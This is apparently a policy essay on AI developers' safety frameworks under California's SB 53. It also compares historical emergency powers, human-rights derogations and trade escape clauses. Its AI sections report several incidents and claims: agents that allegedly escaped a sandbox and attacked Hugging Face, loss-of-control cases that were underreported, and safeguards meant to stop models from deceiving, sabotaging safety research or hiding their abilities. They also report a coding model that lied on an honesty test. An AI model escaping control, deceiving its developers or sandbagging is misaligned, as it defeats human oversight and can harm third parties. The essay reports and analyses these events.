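Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the older policy more comprehensive and chose to assess it for that reason.

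The split probably leaves the voluntary clauses outside the duty to comply. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it was changing a document that it no longer used to satisfy SB 53. If OpenAI invoked its clause on rivals without announcing it, it would breach the *Preparedness Framework* but not necessarily the law. The announcement requirement, which does the most to justify the clause, is therefore hard to enforce.

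The separation isn't complete, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI falsely claimed to be more protective than a rival, the attorney general might have a case. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of who decides. A lawyer could argue that this brings parts of the *Preparedness Framework* under SB 53.

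Companies have good reasons to keep two documents. The laws use their own definitions of risk and set thresholds for computing power, while a voluntary policy can cover dangers that no legislator has considered. A company may also be more willing to try ambitious promises if a badly drafted sentence can't lead to a lawsuit. But the law then enforces only the promises the company felt safest making, and competitive pressure can still weaken the others.

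### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect, before OpenAI had split its commitments. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the model's safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*, "activating the associated safeguards". It gave the model this rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

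The Midas Project alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the framework called for protections against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. Unlike filters that block users' hacking requests, these protections are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project could find no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

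OpenAI replied that the extra protections were required only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intention in the safety report. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and so didn't need them.

The two readings give different results for the same model:

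| The model has | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber ability and long-range autonomy | Misalignment safeguards required | Misalignment safeguards required |
| High cyber ability without long-range autonomy | Misalignment safeguards required | Not required |

The idea behind OpenAI's reading is sensible, since a model that can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to carry out a dangerous one of its own. But several critics, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, didn't find the original wording ambiguous. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. That suggests somebody at OpenAI noticed the problem before the release.

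OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason for caution, but it resolved the doubt about autonomy in favour of release. On the public evidence, the Midas Project has the better argument about caution, though a court might accept OpenAI's reading of the text.

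OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be public. So no court has decided who should interpret an ambiguous framework, or whether a company can clarify one in the same report that announces a release.

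Google faced a related complaint that month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark. Google told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it leaves each developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that description.

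### The missing risk tiers and California's lawsuit

In September, after the new document came out, the Midas Project alleged three more violations by OpenAI, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers that its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes. It had assessed the models under the *Preparedness Framework*, which has no category for loss of control.

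OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and its framework gives it some leeway. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. But SB 53 requires a developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and defines that risk to include a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed this danger under its framework, it should have published a summary. If it didn't, it needs to explain why an assessment wasn't appropriate or practicable for the most capable model it had released.

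California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified.

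The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Its title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

SB 53 provides only a fine for a developer that breaks its framework. Under the older unfair competition and nuisance laws, California is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as any profits from the alleged violations. Fines under these laws are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than a $1 million penalty.

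SB 53 is also poorly suited to the July attack. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack triggered no disclosure rule. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

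A developer's duty to follow its own framework might have been more useful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists as a security measure that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outside connections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from such an environment. OpenAI could answer that it did restrict the connections and that the agents broke through. A court would have to decide whether the framework commits OpenAI only to having these restrictions or also to ensuring that they work.

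### What the twelve frameworks commit companies to

A legal duty to follow a safety framework requires only as much as the framework itself does. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 Seoul summit. They scored each against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm commitments more credit than discretionary ones. One or more researchers scored each framework, and others checked the results for consistency.

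In the revised 2026 version of the study, the median score is 18 per cent. Anthropic leads with 34 per cent and OpenAI has 33, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon have 18 each, and Cohere comes last with 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

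The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company that writes little will score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, before it dropped its commitment to pause. Neither company's score covers the separate document it now uses for legal compliance.

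Several of the findings bear on enforcement. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can check. Most use discretionary language about pausing, such as "may consider", which makes it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a company broke its commitment. Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6 per cent.

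A numerical commitment is easier to enforce than a vague one. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but under it the attorney general would have had an unusually simple case against xAI, and none against a company that had promised only to "take honesty into account".

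SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum requirements, as the EU code partly does, or by requiring outside audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. G42 already promises such an audit every year. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for one roughly every year, but it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

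## What became of older emergency and escape clauses

Most of the clauses in AI laws and company frameworks are too new to have much of a record. Governments have used emergency powers and escape clauses in other fields for decades, and researchers have counted how often and for how long. The outcomes so far have varied. Britain's emergency authorisations for Covid tests ended, while France turned a temporary order to keep phone and internet data into a yearly one.

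### Theories of emergency power

The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no law can define in advance what an emergency is or what it will require. He concluded that whoever decides that one exists holds the real power, whatever the constitution provides. If he was right, wording an emergency clause's trigger carefully achieves little, and the clause's effect depends almost entirely on who applies it.

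The philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* (2003) that exceptional powers have become a normal way of governing, even in democracies. One of his examples is the decree of February 1933 that suspended basic rights after the Reichstag fire. Nobody repealed it, so the Nazi state relied for 12 years on an emergency measure issued under a democratic constitution.

Oren Gross, a law professor, also worries that exceptions spread into ordinary law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he suggested that officials who face a catastrophe may have to break the law, admit it openly, and let the public decide afterwards whether to approve or punish them. The law stays unchanged, and the risk of punishment gives officials a reason to be sure before they act.

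In 1861, while Congress was out of session, Abraham Lincoln blockaded southern ports and enlarged the army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to approve them. Congress approved the troop increases and later some other measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021), scholars agree that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court effectively restrained him. Approval after the fact is a weak check when refusing it would mean sending soldiers home during a war.

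Bruce Ackerman, also a law professor, wanted emergency powers to become harder to keep over time. Under his proposal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the president could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent, so just over a fifth of the legislators could then end the emergency by voting no.

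Schmitt and Agamben give reasons to expect formal limits on emergency powers to fail. Ackerman thought such limits could work if the powers expired by default and someone other than the executive had to renew them. The United States has tested default expiry since 1976.

### The US National Emergencies Act

In 1972 the Senate set up a committee to study the effects of ending an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The committee found that three other emergencies were still in force, including one declared in 1970 over a postal strike. It also found about 470 legal provisions that gave the president extra powers in emergencies.

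Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which was meant to limit how long an emergency lasts but doesn't define one. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Each chamber of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Originally, the two chambers could also end it by simple majorities, without the president's signature.

The six-month reviews soon stopped. During the debate on the bill, Representative Romano Mazzoli had said that Congress was deliberately forcing itself to confront the problem periodically. A Senate committee considered the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) identifies no public record of Congress discussing whether to end an emergency between then and the Congress of 2005–2006. Congress now treats the six-month rule as an opportunity to vote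 rather than a duty.

The Supreme Court then removed the strongest check. In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 case about immigration, it ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress therefore needs two thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 majorities in both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they couldn't override him. By February 2025 members had introduced 16 such resolutions. Only one had become law, and it ended the Covid emergency in April 2023, more than three years after the declaration.

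The number of emergencies in force has grown. Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019) reported 30 in February 2019, the Congressional Research Service counted 37 in November 2021, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025) put the figure at 48.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 89 emergencies declared between November 1979 and July 2025. In late June 2026, 45 of them were clearly still in force, including 24 that were more than ten years old. The status of six more is unclear. Presidents had revoked 32, though they replaced several with new emergencies on much the same subject. Congress had ended one. Only five appear to have lapsed because no president renewed them, including the emergency over the 2009 flu pandemic.

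The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property after militants took American hostages in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The latest renewal is the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November. Its stated reasons are that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the two countries are still implementing the agreements of January 1981. Neither is a sudden event, and both could remain true for decades.

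A separate Iran emergency from 1995 shows how little the end date can matter. President Obama renewed it early, in January 2017, and the next renewal didn't come until March 2018. The Brennan Center notes that the emergency had technically lapsed for two months, but the government went on renewing it as before.

Nearly all these emergencies support economic sanctions, so the totals are less alarming than they look. A 1977 law lets the president restrict foreign transactions only during a declared emergency, so a president must declare one to freeze a warlord's bank account, for example. Congress could have created a permanent sanctions power with its own conditions. Instead, presidents have relied on emergency declarations for decades, making them a standing, though mostly narrow, route for sanctions.

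The wider powers raise more serious concerns. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) finds that President Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor had in a whole presidency, leaving out orders that rely on the sanctions law. Diamond works for an environmental law group that opposes many of these orders, and he counts any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". But his main example supports the concern. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, saying the country produced too little power, even though his administration was setting out to block new wind farms. He renewed it a year later without further explanation.

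Courts have more often limited what presidents do in an emergency than questioned whether one exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because they went beyond the powers Congress had granted. The following month he renewed the underlying emergency over trade deficits. Diamond points out that nearly 100 emergency provisions require nothing beyond the declaration itself, which leaves judges little to enforce.

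A bipartisan bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would bring the law closer to Ackerman's design. An emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to The Preamble. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) would bar a president who failed to get approval for a power from using it again in that emergency for the rest of the term. A House committee unanimously approved an earlier version in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

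### Derogations from human rights treaties

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human rights conventions allow a state to suspend some rights in an emergency. Under the covenant, the emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the state may do only what the situation strictly requires. It must tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension will end. It can never suspend certain rights, such as the ban on torture. As written, this clause is stricter than most of those in AI rules.

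Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, collected the notices that states had filed under the three treaties and found 586 derogations by 33 states, although their records for the American convention were incomplete before 2001. They then used the US State Department's annual human rights reports to identify emergencies, including ones that governments never declared. Between 1977 and 2007, countries that had joined at least one of the treaties had a combined 1,193 years with an emergency. Governments had a derogation in force in only about a fifth of those years.

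Those governments were disproportionately democratic. The study's estimates imply that, with other factors held constant, the odds of derogating were about two and a half times as high in stable democracies as elsewhere, and about twice as high where courts could review the executive's decisions. Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute this to domestic politics. A government that answers to voters and judges files a notice with the UN to persuade them that its restrictions are lawful and temporary, whereas an unaccountable government can lock up its opponents without filing one.

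A government that has declared few derogations may therefore be peaceful or may be breaking the treaty without declaring them. The record of US agencies was similarly ambiguous in April 2026, when reporters found one waiver and several systems that had missed the deadline without one.

Totals can also make a country look worse than it is. Peru filed the most derogations, 264 of the 586, partly because its constitution limits each state of emergency to 60 days and requires a new declaration to extend it. Its officials therefore had to justify themselves every two months, while Israel has kept a single derogation in force since 1991.

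Most notices contained the required details. On average, 89 per cent named the suspended rights and 86 per cent gave an expected duration. Stable democracies were more likely to provide both, and countries with courts that could review the executive were much more likely to give a duration, so voters and judges there had specific commitments to hold the government to.

Democracy was less reliable at ending derogations. Countries that had derogated recently were more likely to do so again. Stable democracies and countries with strong courts usually stopped fairly soon when violence was low, but under extreme violence they too derogated for years. The study identifies five stable democracies with strong courts that derogated for at least five years in a row: Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom.

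The British government suspended protections against arbitrary detention over the conflict in Northern Ireland from 1976 to 1984 and again from 1988 to 2001. It then suspended them for foreign terrorism suspects until 2005. Britain's highest court ruled against this last suspension because it applied only to foreigners. Turkey scaled back its suspension of rights in stages, lifting restrictions in some provinces in 1991 and restoring most of the suspended rights elsewhere in 1992.

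Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that fears that derogations would undermine the treaties were overstated, at least for democracies with strong courts and little violence. They concede that their theory doesn't fully explain long derogations. Their measure of courts records only whether a court has the power to review the executive, not whether its judges are willing to. The pattern may have changed since. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of Covid derogations, finds that the countries that used them, including Guatemala with 18 filings and Peru with 17, don't match the earlier result on democracies.

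### Trade safeguards and the price of an exception

Trade agreements offer a closer parallel to competitor clauses, because pressure from foreign rivals triggers the exception. A government that has promised low tariffs may raise them temporarily if a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry or threatens to. Trade lawyers call this exception a "safeguard", a usage unrelated to the safeguards on an AI model.

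The World Trade Organization's rules, in force since 1995, strictly limit such tariffs. A national authority must first investigate, hear importers and exporters, and publish its findings. In urgent cases a government can act on a preliminary finding, but only for 200 days. The full measure may last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must relax it gradually if it lasts more than a year. Afterwards the government normally can't impose another on the same product for as long as the first one lasted, or for two years if that is longer.

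The government is also supposed to compensate the countries whose exports it restricts, usually by lowering other tariffs. If the two sides can't agree on compensation, those countries may raise their own tariffs to a similar extent. They must wait three years first if imports rose in absolute terms and the restriction follows the rules.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why such a price can hold an agreement together. Governments can't predict how much political pressure they will face. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks the agreement, and the others stop cooperating. But if using the clause costs nothing, governments use it whenever it is convenient. Their mathematical model shows that negotiators should set the cost high enough to deter routine use, but low enough that a government under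 extreme pressure will use the clause instead of breaking the agreement.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, protecting the steel industry is worth 20 to a government in a normal year and 100 in a crisis, and the whole agreement is worth 60.

| Cost of using the clause | Normal year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| No clause exists | Keeps the agreement | Breaks the agreement |
| 0 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
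| 40 | Keeps the rule | Uses the clause and pays |
| 70 | Keeps the rule | Breaks the agreement |

If the cost is between 20 and 60, the government uses the clause only in a crisis, when it prefers paying to losing the agreement. Paying also shows the other countries that the crisis is real, which they can't easily check. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) likewise assumes that each government knows its own political pressures better than its partners do.

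Governments have used the clause sparingly. In the organisation's first 25 years, they opened roughly 400 safeguard investigations and imposed roughly 200 measures, compared with about 6,000 anti-dumping investigations, which concern goods that a foreign company sells abroad at unfairly low prices. Anti-dumping duties require no compensation, can target a single country, and can be renewed every five years without limit. The two remedies address different complaints, so governments couldn't always choose between them. But an industry under pressure from imports often has a plausible case for either, and its government then has good reason to prefer anti-dumping duties.

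In one well-known case, the threat of retaliation did lead a government to withdraw its tariffs early. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel, planned to last three years. The World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs that December.

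Time limits can work too, though governments may look for another route when the limit is reached. The EU restricted steel imports for the full eight years allowed, from July 2018 to June 2026. Before the restrictions expired, the European Commission proposed new ones to replace them. This meant changing the rule itself, which required legislation and negotiations with trading partners, so the time limit at least forced the Commission to argue for the change openly.

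### Emergency provisions across countries

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared how easily these provisions let a government declare an emergency and what extra powers they give it. They then examined how many people died in natural disasters. One would expect fewer deaths where the government can act more freely.

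They found that the more advantages the constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The link was stronger where declaring an emergency was easy. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The result is a correlation, and badly run countries may be more likely to have both loose constitutions and poor disaster relief. But it doesn't support the usual argument for wider emergency powers, which is that they save lives.

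### Which limits could hold a company

End dates worked best when the person who wanted an extension had to persuade somebody else or give something up. They became a formality when presidents could renew their own emergencies by writing a paragraph. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is better than the American law because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each report that relies heavily on it. But unlike in Ackerman's scheme, the threshold for approval never rises, and the directors have a duty to a company that profits when they approve.

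Publicity restrained governments that had to face voters and independent judges. OpenAI's clause on rivals also requires a public announcement, but it is less clear who would then punish the company. Its customers might welcome a model that refuses fewer requests. Most people whom a pathogen could kill are not customers and have no vote in the company. Employees and journalists could apply some pressure, but a prosecutor would struggle to enforce the promise.

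None of the competitor clauses places a burden on a company that uses it, and a developer that lowers its protections because of a rival saves money and keeps its customers. A clause could require an outside audit, a delay, or a cap on the number of users until the protections are restored. But the trade model also shows why such conditions are hard to impose on a company that writes its own rules. A government that finds an escape clause too burdensome has to break an agreement that benefits it greatly, whereas a company can amend its framework and lose little.

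An agreement between developers, such as the shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, could change this. A company that broke the agreement would risk releasing all the others from their promises. Because it would have something to lose, an exception with burdensome conditions might then be worth writing. Like the trade rules, the exception could require an investigation, a time limit and a waiting period before anyone could use it again.

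Compensation is less suited to AI risks. An exporter who loses sales can recover them through lower tariffs on something else, but nobody can compensate the victims of an epidemic in this way. For such harms, the human rights treaties offer a better model, because they exclude a few protections from the escape clause altogether. The nearest equivalent in a developer's framework is Anthropic's promise to maintain its current protections against known biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But Anthropic can delete that promise by itself, which no government can do to the covenant's ban on torture.
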